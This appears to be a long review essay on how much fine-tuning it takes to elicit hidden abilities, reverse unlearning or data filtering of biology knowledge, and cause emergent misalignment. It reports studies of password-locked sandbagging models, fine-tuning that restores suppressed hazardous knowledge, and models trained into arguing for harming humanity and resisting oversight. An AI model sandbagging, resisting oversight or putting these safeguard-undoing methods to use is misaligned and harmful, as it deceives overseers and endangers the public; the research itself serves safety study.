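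The measured gain also depends on the starting score. Morris and colleagues give the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Training 13 parameters raised it to between 91% and 92%, which is a gain of about 15 points from the lower starting score but less than 4 from the higher one. If bad formatting has lowered the starting score, an experimenter will credit a small dose with bringing out an ability that the model was already showing.

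Another objection is that many of these results come from Qwen models. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 needs about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama 3 to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, part of its improvement comes from recalling familiar problems, and a curve measured on Qwen would overstate how easily other models gain the ability to reason.

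Neither objection explains all the results. Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 trained parameters, and the Qwen models also improved on much harder tests. But the evidence is almost entirely from mathematics, and Morris and colleagues say the results may not carry over to other fields.

### How well artificial locks represent natural ones

A password lock could be unusually easy to undo because the experimenter adds it after the model has fully learned the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models that they trained from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions. Some models learned the task first and the lock afterward, while others learned both together. Those that learned both together needed 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock to the same extent, which is a small difference in potency, and every model eventually unlocked.

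A more serious difference is that Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models to give good answers whenever the password was present. Even without the password, those answers may be easier to bring out than an ability the models were never trained to use. The researchers therefore consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about abilities that testers miss by accident. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of their own goals.

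The cause of the underperformance also matters, so success against one kind of sandbagging is weak evidence about another. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train some models to do badly, without a password, whenever a question looked like part of an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95 to 101% of the gap in these models too. But in three of four usable runs of a variant that wrote out its answers freely, no graft recovered the ability without damaging the text. A direction measured on models prompted to underperform recovered about 0% in models locked by fine-tuning.

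There is some evidence that a single demonstration can also bring out abilities that were never locked behind a password. *Bits That Count* (2026) found that one example was often enough to get much of a model's best performance on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, provided that the model already had the relevant knowledge.

A model needs much more training data to recover an ability that is partly missing than one that is only hidden. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters whose pretraining data contained only 3% of the usual amount of text about the programming language Rust. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on all the data. When its training continued on the full data, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the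 other model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. This is a small share of a pretraining run but far more than one demonstration. The doses measured in password-locked models are therefore probably at the low end of what a natural case would need.

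## Why bringing out an ability takes less data than teaching one

Two models with the same test score can need very different amounts of fine-tuning to improve. Suppose two models both score 25% on a four-choice chemistry test, which is what guessing would give. One learned chemistry in pretraining, but later training taught it to answer badly. The other has never seen any chemistry. A single demonstration may be enough to get the first model to use its chemistry knowledge again, while the second has to learn the subject fact by fact.

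In the Hill equation, the two models have the same E0 and possibly the same Emax, but their half-effect doses could differ by a factor of thousands. The starting score therefore can't distinguish them. Donoway and colleagues point out that accuracy during training can't either, because both kinds of model improve with more data. They call the quick improvement elicitation and the slow one teaching, and propose distinguishing them by measuring how much information the model takes in.

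### Counting the bits a model absorbs

The measure, excess description length or EDL, starts from the loss on a single example. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/16 costs 4. For n distinct examples,

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{final}}$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_final is the finished model's average loss on new examples from the same source.

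Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time in a code based on the model's predictions, so an answer to which the model assigns a high probability takes few bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, which keeps the copies identical. The total number of bits Alice sends is the sum in the formula. If the model had been as good at the start as it was at the end, the answers would have taken only about n × L_final bits. The difference is the information that the model learned and can use on new questions.

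The table shows the losses of two invented models, which both start at 4 bits. The loss of the model that has the ability falls to 1 bit after one example, then to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, where it stays. The loss of the model that lacks the ability falls by 0.1 bits with each example.

| Training examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability: final loss | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Has the ability: EDL | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
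| Has the ability: EDL per example | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| Lacks the ability: final loss | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Lacks the ability: EDL | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 70.3 |
| Lacks the ability: EDL per example | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.9 |

After four examples, the model with the ability has an EDL of (4 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.4) − 4 × 0.3 = 4.8 bits. The other has an EDL of (4 + 3.9 + 3.8 + 3.7) − 4 × 3.6 = 1.0 bit. The model that already had the ability has absorbed more information, so a low EDL alone doesn't indicate elicitation. The comparison has to be between models at equal performance. To reach a loss of 0.3 bits, the model with the ability absorbs 4.8 bits and the other absorbs 70.3.

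In the model that has the ability, each new example adds less than the one before from the start, whereas in the model that lacks it, each adds more while learning is under way. Donoway and colleagues propose using these two patterns to tell elicitation from teaching.

Training on random answers gives an EDL of zero. If each answer is a random letter from A to D, it takes 2 bits to encode before training, and a new one still takes 2 bits afterward. A model that memorizes the random letters and becomes overconfident does worse on new ones, which makes its EDL negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that the average EDL cannot be negative as long as no update is expected to make the model worse on new examples.

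The sum includes only the first pass over the data. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a password-locked model on one demonstration hundreds of times, the repetitions could add to its EDL only by lowering the final loss. EDL is therefore closer to a measure of how much the model absorbed than of how much training it received. It also depends on the training method, so the same examples give a different EDL at a different learning rate. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real feature of learning, but they advise holding the training method fixed when comparing models. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning.

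### Choosing among rules the model already has

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show how the two patterns could arise. In one, called hypothesis collapse, a learner already has a set of possible rules for a task and only needs to find out which one applies. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules, and each gives a different answer to every question. The learner gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, so its loss on the first example is 3 bits. Seeing that answer leaves only one rule, so the loss on every later question is zero. One example therefore gives an EDL of 3 bits and the full response. The half-effect dose is below one example, as it often was for password-locked programming.

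The general version of this argument has a flaw, because its two assumptions can both hold only when the number of rules equals the number of possible answers. Donoway and colleagues consider m rules and k possible answers. They assume that exactly one rule gives the correct answer and that every possible answer comes from the same number of rules, m/k. They conclude that one example adds log k bits to EDL but improves generalization by log m bits, which would let a yes-or-no answer settle a choice among thousands of rules. But if only one rule gives the correct answer, m/k must equal 1, so log k and log m are the same.

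Dropping the condition about equal numbers creates a different problem. Suppose 1 rule out of 1,024 gives the answer "yes" and the others all give "no". A learner that has no idea which rule is right gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so if "yes" is correct, encoding the answer takes 10 bits. Donoway and colleagues put the maximum for a yes-or-no answer at 1 bit. Such examples are rare for this learner, though. Averaged over all 1,024 possibilities, the answer provides about 0.01 bits. An answer can't on average provide more information about the rule than its entropy (the average number of bits needed to encode it), although Donoway and colleagues write that it can.

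The basic idea still holds, because a demonstration is usually much longer than one word. With yes-or-no answers, each example halves the number of remaining rules at best, so choosing among 1,024 rules takes ten examples even with the best possible questions. A 200-token answer that carries half a bit per token contains 100 bits, enough in principle to choose among 2^100 rules. This fits the difference that Greenblatt and colleagues found between programming and multiple-choice questions. However, a language model may need many passes over an example, whereas the toy learner updates perfectly after one.

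### Collecting separate facts

A task that depends on many unrelated facts behaves differently. Donoway and colleagues model it on the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get at least one of every item in a set. For 100 facts, with each example teaching one fact at random, the average is

$$100 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100}\right) \approx 519$$

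Most of these examples repeat facts that the model has already seen. The last missing fact alone takes 100 further examples on average.

The model's score can rise before it has seen 500 examples, because a hundred random examples already cover about 63 of the 100 facts. The shape of the curve depends on how many facts each test question requires. The table gives the expected score for three kinds of test, assuming that one exposure is enough to learn a fact and that the model never guesses correctly.

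| Random examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each question needs 1 fact | 39% | 63% | 87% | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| Each question needs 5 facts | 1% | 10% | 48% | 78% | 97% | over 99% |
| Each question needs all 100 facts | 0% | 0% | 0% | under 1% | 51% | 92% |

The half-effect dose is 69 examples when a question needs one fact, a little over 200 when it needs five, and about 500 when it needs all the facts. Only the test with the hardest questions appears to have a threshold. The model learns facts at the same rate in all three cases, so the sudden rise in the score again comes from the test.

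Donoway and colleagues describe the all-or-nothing case in their main text, where EDL accelerates as the model approaches full coverage, at roughly 460 examples for 100 facts. The calculation in their appendix instead assumes that the loss falls with each new fact. By its formula, total EDL grows fastest at about 100 examples, and EDL per example peaks at about 179. The peak that indicates teaching should therefore appear at quite different numbers of examples under the two versions.

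In both versions, the limit is how much information the model has to get from the training data. If each fact contains 10 bits, the model has to absorb about 1,000 bits to learn 100 facts, and a better training method can't reduce that. In hypothesis collapse, the facts are already in the weights, so the training data only has to identify the rule that uses them.

### Format as a confounder

Fine-tuning also teaches a model how to format its answers, and this can look like elicitation. Suppose a model knows half the answers to a test but scores zero because it writes them in a format that the grading program doesn't accept. One example teaches it the right format, which raises its score to 50%. Learning the other half of the answers then takes several hundred examples. The half-effect dose for the whole curve is one example, although that example taught the model nothing about the subject.

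Format can also distort EDL, because it is easy to learn and improves predictions on every new example. Donoway and colleagues expect that when a model is learning something new, learning the format will cause a temporary dip in EDL per example, which could hide the rise that indicates teaching. However, their appendix describes EDL per example rising from the start, while the model learns the format and the ability together. The early part of such a curve is therefore hard to interpret.

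One recommendation is to score only the tokens that contain the answer, or to teach the format before the experiment begins. Another check would be to train a copy of the model on correctly formatted but shuffled answers, since any improvement in that copy must come from the format.

### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

*Bits That Count* applied EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level of performance.

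Donoway and colleagues summarize what appear to be the same experiments. The models were Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As the data set grew, EDL per token fell steadily for elicitation but rose at first for teaching. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

The most convincing experiment changed what a model knew beforehand. Researchers first taught it a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, which cut the information needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The pattern for the later task also changed from teaching to elicitation. Because the researchers introduced the difference in knowledge themselves, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of two different models, which could reflect differences in their size or design.

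The experiments also measured how much information a small set of trained weights, such as a LoRA adapter, can absorb before it falls behind full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. An adapter with a million parameters would begin to fall behind at 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation, but only above a million bits in teaching. Donoway and colleagues leave open the theoretical question of why the same adapter reaches its limit sooner when the model already has the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which fitted the logistic curve for trained parameters, also suggests that parameter counts could help distinguish elicitation from teaching.

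*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures something similar without EDL. It uses the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the pretrained model. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes were enough for strong performance. But after pretraining alone, strong performance often took megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant, reduced this to less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits).

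These results show that the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching it is a matter of degree. If a model needs only a few hundred bits to do a task, it clearly has the ability already. A model that needs a gigabyte still has something useful for the task, but a gigabyte is a sizable fraction of a whole language model, so it would be odd to call the ability merely hidden.

### Knowledge that unlearning has suppressed

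This distinction matters for attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Unlearning is further training intended to delete such knowledge while leaving the rest intact. If it succeeds, anyone who wants the knowledge back has to teach it to the model again. If it only suppresses the knowledge, a small number of fine-tuning examples should be enough to bring it back.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether a model still holds facts after unlearning. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of those facts and tested it on others. Accuracy on the others returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Nobody could guess these facts from the fine-tuning data, so the model must still have had them in its weights.

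Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods and found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the lost performance. Even without training, rephrasing a question or putting five solved examples in the prompt could raise accuracy on the supposedly deleted knowledge more than tenfold.

The smallest dose needed is less clear than these results might suggest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares ten earlier studies that used fine-tuning to recover biological knowledge from protected models. The largest run in each study used between 2 and 54,258 distinct examples. Łucki and colleagues, for instance, used up to 1,000 examples and 3,000 training steps. Some runs continued long after the knowledge had returned. O'Brien and colleagues judge overall that several hundred steps or fewer are consistently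 enough to undo the existing protection methods, which gives an upper bound on the half-effect dose.

Deeb and Roger also warn against testing unlearning on facts that experimenters added through fine-tuning, because methods can look more robust on those facts than on knowledge from pretraining. Here too, planted knowledge may be a poor substitute for natural knowledge.

### Knowledge that filtering has kept out

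*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier research that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. The alternative is to keep the relevant text out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. In the final stage, a weaker version used a second program to keep some harmless documents that the keyword list had flagged.

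O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to biological weapons. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore excluded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models 34% and 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The filtered models showed no apparent net loss of general knowledge outside biology.

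O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice tests. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, with biological research removed. Both gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio and the gap stayed at about 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the difference.

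O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, and they remained resistant more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The dose was only about 1/1,800 of the pretraining tokens, but it is a lower bound on the amount needed to restore the knowledge fully, because the training stopped before that point.

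The contrast with unlearning was clearest when the fine-tuning text had nothing to do with biology. Training on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. We would expect this from the distinction between elicitation and teaching, because unrelated text can bring out biology knowledge only if it is already in the weights.

Filtered models still did well on questions accompanied by a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed facts without removing the ability to use them when they appeared in the prompt. No safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

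Filtering seems to work much less well against bad behavior that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text, on 3,900 harmful examples for five epochs. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant, and it was more vulnerable when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers. The researchers suspect that filtering protects against precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not against tendencies such as complying with harmful requests.

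The two toy models suggest that a few examples are enough to make a model comply instead of refusing because any capable model can already follow either rule. Scientific knowledge is more like a large collection of separate facts, and a model that never saw them has to learn each one.

### Relearning speed as a test of removal

If a model takes longer to relearn removed knowledge than suppressed knowledge, researchers could use the relearning curve to tell whether a method has removed knowledge or only suppressed it. The curve would be imperfect evidence, because other factors also affect how fast a model learns.

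*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example. The input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is the same as x, and the model's output is a × x, where a is its only trainable weight. With a = 0, the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and one training step of the right size moves a from 0 to 1, which solves the task. The model's design makes the answer easy to learn even from this starting point.

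Rosati and colleagues then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. A model's weights can be changed in many ways that leave its answers identical but alter how it responds to training. They rewrote the weights in this way, without adding any data, and fine-tuned each version on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates with three random seeds.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
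|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights closed the whole gap on the training questions and about 60% of the gap on the held-out ones. The slowed unfiltered model took 225 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 125 for the original. It also finished below the original filtered model on held-out questions, even though it was trained on all the text the filter removed. A tester who saw only these curves would probably conclude that the unfiltered model lacked the knowledge.

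In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues go further and call the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* an artifact of how O'Brien and colleagues wrote the weights. Their results don't support that strong a claim. A model can memorize the answers to training questions without having known the subject, so held-out accuracy is the better measure of retained knowledge. On held-out questions, the faster version of the filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one. With three seeds, that gap is a little under twice its standard error, so it is only suggestive. The runs were also far shorter than the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues used. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and say that filtering can still be useful.

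Their experiment with a tiny version of the language model BERT is a clearer counterexample. A copy that had never been trained on the target task learned it in about 75 steps, while copies that had learned the task and then been made to unlearn it took about 252 steps on average to relearn it. Judged by relearning speed alone, the copies that had once known the task would seem to know less about it than the one that never had. Rewriting the weights of one unlearned copy cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25 without changing the answers it gave before relearning began.

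A model can't have less than zero knowledge of a task, so at least part of the unlearned copies' resistance must come from something that made the task harder to learn. That added difficulty may be useful as protection, but it means that slow relearning doesn't measure how much knowledge is missing. Relearning speed also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into weight updates. *DETER* (2026) reports that fine-tuning is less effective when its optimizer differs from the pretraining optimizer, so two models missing the same knowledge could relearn at different speeds.

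The order of pretraining data also matters. Rosati and colleagues trained versions of a small model on the same data, but placed the target-task examples at different points in training. The models generally relearned the task faster when those examples had come later.

Conversely, fast learning can make it look as if a model already knew a fact when it didn't. A model with good general knowledge of biology may learn a new biological fact quickly. Deeb and Roger's design avoids this problem by testing facts that the fine-tuning data doesn't reveal. Adding a comparison model that never saw the facts would make the test even stronger, because any gain in that model must come from guessing, format or general knowledge.

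The relearning test is therefore much better at detecting retained knowledge than at proving its absence. If facts that nobody could guess come back, they were still in the weights, but a better fine-tuning method might recover facts that don't come back. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks set only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do. The case for filtering relies partly on the record of what went into the training data, although a filter can miss documents. Measuring relearning in bits would not solve this problem, because EDL depends on the course of training, and rewriting the weights changes that course even when the model's knowledge stays the same.

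## Whether broad misalignment has a threshold

Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behavior that can follow training on narrow bad examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment*, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave dangerous advice and argued for wiping out humanity in conversations that didn't involve programming.

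*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in that experiment, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a broader set of 48. The insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect, because most of the misalignment disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

Betley and colleagues also compared data sets of different sizes. For the same number of training steps, 500 distinct examples caused less misalignment than 6,000. Repeating examples didn't make up for having fewer of them, although it often did when Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked hidden abilities with one demonstration. The comparison shows that misalignment increases with the number of distinct examples, but not where the increase begins.

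*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the effect in much smaller models, with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. Training a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix was enough. One model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. The medical and financial sets still contained about 6,000 examples each, so these experiments reduced the number of trained weights far more than the amount of data. Turner and colleagues also reported that the change happened suddenly during training.

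Domingues and colleagues count a change in behavior as emergent misalignment only if both the question and the bad content of the answer lie outside the subject of the training data, and the change doesn't come from a general loss of ability. They therefore don't count bad medical advice from a model that was trained on bad medical advice.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Researchers use the word "threshold" for three different claims, which need different evidence.

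A true threshold is a dose below which fine-tuning has no effect on broad behavior. An experiment can only bound the size of an effect, not show that it is exactly zero. Evidence for a threshold would therefore require several doses below the supposed threshold and enough test questions to show that the effect at each is close to zero. A smooth curve fitted to the higher doses would also have to predict a clearly larger effect at those low doses, because a steep Hill curve can look like a threshold.

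A detection limit is a dose below which the test can't distinguish the effect from noise. It should fall when the test improves, for example when it adds questions or replaces a yes-or-no cutoff with a continuous score. A model that gives no misaligned answers out of 440 independent ones could still have a true rate of about 0.7%. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Many published rates are this low. Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found a rate of 0.68%, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning.

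A sudden transition is an abrupt change in the model's weights or activations during one training run. To establish one, researchers have to save the model every few steps, measure it on a continuous scale, and find the jump at a similar point in repeated runs. To explain misalignment, the jump also has to coincide with a change in the model's behavior. The dose here is the number of training steps, so a sudden transition doesn't imply a threshold in the harmful share of the data. Runs with harmful shares of 25%, 50% and 75% could each include a jump that grows with the share, and their final scores would still form a smooth curve.

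### Mixtures of correct and incorrect answers

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000-example mixtures of correct and incorrect answers to test how much of the data has to be bad to cause misalignment. With subtly incorrect health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers (1,500 examples) were incorrect. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75% (4,500 examples) and was mild.

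Part of that difference may come from the test, because models trained on code often answer unrelated questions with code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned. Wang and colleagues warn that their figures are not a lower limit, because earlier attacks had changed models' behavior with much smaller shares of poisoned data.

The model changed internally at doses too low to raise its misalignment score. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to break the model's activations down into 2.1 million features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. The feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the code or health answers were incorrect,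 though the misalignment score was still 0%.

This is good evidence against a true threshold above 5% inside GPT-4o, but weaker evidence about the model's answers, since a feature could become more active without yet changing any of them. Wang and colleagues think the model learned such characters from its pretraining text. Training on bad advice would strengthen these characters because they make bad advice more probable, and their other traits would then appear in other contexts. If so, broad misalignment resembles a latent capability, which a small dose can bring out.

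The choice of test questions can also hide misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful. The models could look aligned on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and they did so more often as the harmful share rose. A tester who used only ordinary questions could have reported a threshold above 30%.

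Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, explicitly claim a threshold at 50% incorrect data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, with 10 to 90% of the examples incorrect. They report noticeable effects on moral alignment in finance, health and law only above 75% incorrect data, and none in coding. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they write that misaligned and dangerous outputs rose tenfold with only 10 to 25% incorrect data.

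The experiment also lacks a model fine-tuned entirely on correct answers. The curves use the original GPT-4o as their 100% point, so they combine the effect of the incorrect data with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Ouyang and colleagues describe the curves as logarithmic, which would mean performance changes gradually, with no threshold at 50% or anywhere else.

### A series of doses with a known margin of error

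Kaplan's October 2026 experiment has the control and error estimates that the earlier studies lacked. Every training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions. The answers were all correct in one set, all subtly harmful in another, and mixed in the rest. Each larger dose included the harmful answers from all the smaller ones, and every model received the same amount of training. Kaplan compared each model with the one trained only on correct answers, which removes the effect of fine-tuning in general.

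Kaplan trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. The main test measured self-interest by checking whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. It had 30 questions, each worded six ways, and a separate model classified the answers. None of the questions were about medicine, so a change on this test counts as emergent.

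In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behavior. Their combined score didn't change detectably, but self-interest and acceptance of human oversight seemed to get worse, so the main experiment used new questions on those two. The results therefore describe the more sensitive behaviors, and an average over all behaviors would probably change less.

Before measuring any effect, Kaplan gave each of 40 model setups all the self-interest questions twice to see how much the scores varied when nothing had changed. The two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 setups, about as many as chance would produce. Most of this variation came from the models' own randomness, not from the classifier.

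Kaplan also calculated the minimum detectable shift, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, and the share of harmful answers to medical questions that were not in the training data.

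| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
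| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score didn't change detectably at any dose up to 75%, including 1%, 5% and 7.5%. At 75%, the 90% confidence interval lies within 3 points of zero, and a second training run gave a similar result. At 90%, the score fell by about 9 points. From these answers alone, the model would seem to have a threshold between 75% and 90%.

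With reasoning off, the same weights showed a steady decline of about 5 points at 25%, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. The 5-point drop isn't distinguishable from zero, but it roughly fits the trend of the larger drops. The training had therefore changed the model well below 90%, and the apparent threshold was present only in the answers it gave after reasoning.

The results for acceptance of oversight were less clear. With reasoning off, acceptance fell by 2 points at 25%, 3 at 50% and 10 at 75%. The test could detect only changes of about 9 points or more, so these scores fit either a threshold above 50% or a smooth curve that starts slowly.

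### Where half of the shift occurs

With reasoning off, the full dose lowered Qwen's self-interest score by 42.9 points, half of which is 21.45. The score had fallen by 15.0 points at a harmful share of 50% and by 30.4 at 75%. On a straight line between those two doses, half of the shift occurs at

$$50 + 25 \times \frac{21.45 - 15.0}{30.4 - 15.0} \approx 60\%$$

With reasoning on, half of the full-dose shift is 6.05 points, and the score had fallen by 1.2 points at 75% and by 8.7 at 90%. The same calculation gives

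$$75 + 15 \times \frac{6.05 - 1.2}{8.7 - 1.2} \approx 85\%$$

Neither figure is a true ED50, because the maximum effect is unknown for both curves. With reasoning off, the score was still falling as the harmful share rose from 90% to 100%, the highest share possible. More harmful examples, or more passes over the same ones, might lower the score further, which would move the halfway point.

Raising the harmful share also reduces the number of correct answers. The model trained on about 3,600 harmful answers and 2,400 correct ones at 60%, and about 5,100 and 900 at 85%. The effect could come from more harmful answers, fewer correct ones or both.

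The two halfway points also mark different amounts of change, about 21 points with reasoning off and 6 with it on. The doses differ more when compared at the same effect. A 12-point drop took the full dose with reasoning on, but a harmful share of only about 43% with it off. The 85% figure is also uncertain because it depends on a single training run at 90%, where the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 4 to 14 points.

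### How reasoning hides the change

With reasoning on, the model trained on correct answers already gave the aligned answer 96.6% of the time, so a small worsening might be hard to see near the top of the scale. Comparing odds can test this explanation. With reasoning off, the share of aligned answers fell from 87.8% with no harmful data to 57.4% when 75% of the data was harmful, which cut the odds of an aligned answer by a factor of 5.3, from 7.2 to 1 to about 1.35 to 1. With reasoning on, the odds started at about 28 to 1. Cutting them by the same factor would leave 84% of answers aligned, a drop of 12 points, compared with the 1.2-point drop Kaplan measured.

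When 50% of the fine-tuning examples are harmful, the same calculation predicts a drop of about 5 points, which the test should usually have detected. At 25%, it predicts a drop of 1.5 points, which the test would probably have missed. The scale's upper limit could therefore hide the change at low doses, but not at 75%, where reasoning must have reduced the effect.

Even a short stretch of reasoning weakened the effect of harmful training. Kaplan limited how many tokens of reasoning Qwen could write before answering. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, self-interest dropped by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points with 256 tokens, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off before it was finished. When all the training answers were harmful, 256 tokens reduced the drop from 40 points to 20, and longer reasoning reduced it to about 16.

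Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless filler. At a harmful share of 75%, the drop was 5 points with the model's own reasoning, 15 with filler and 23 with no reasoning or filler. The benefit of filler is uncertain, since only one of four comparisons between these last two conditions was statistically significant.

One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Kaplan found little sign that the model planned misaligned behavior and then concealed it. Fewer than 2% of replies contained misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

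Qwen's internal activations also changed gradually. Kaplan measured how far they moved in a direction associated with seeking power. The shift was 20% of its full size at a harmful share of 25%, 49% at 50%, 71% at 75% and 94% at 90%. There was no measurable shift at 7.5%, but two training runs at the full dose differed by 16% of the full shift, so a small change could have gone unnoticed.

Harmless fine-tuning can also move these readings. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as harmful answers moved it beyond that point, but did not make the model's behavior less aligned. An internal change at a low dose should therefore be compared with the effect of harmless fine-tuning before it is treated as an early sign of misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues, whose method Kaplan used for the readings, found that internal changes became detectable at about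 the same point in training as misaligned answers, so the early warning in GPT-4o at 5% may not be typical.

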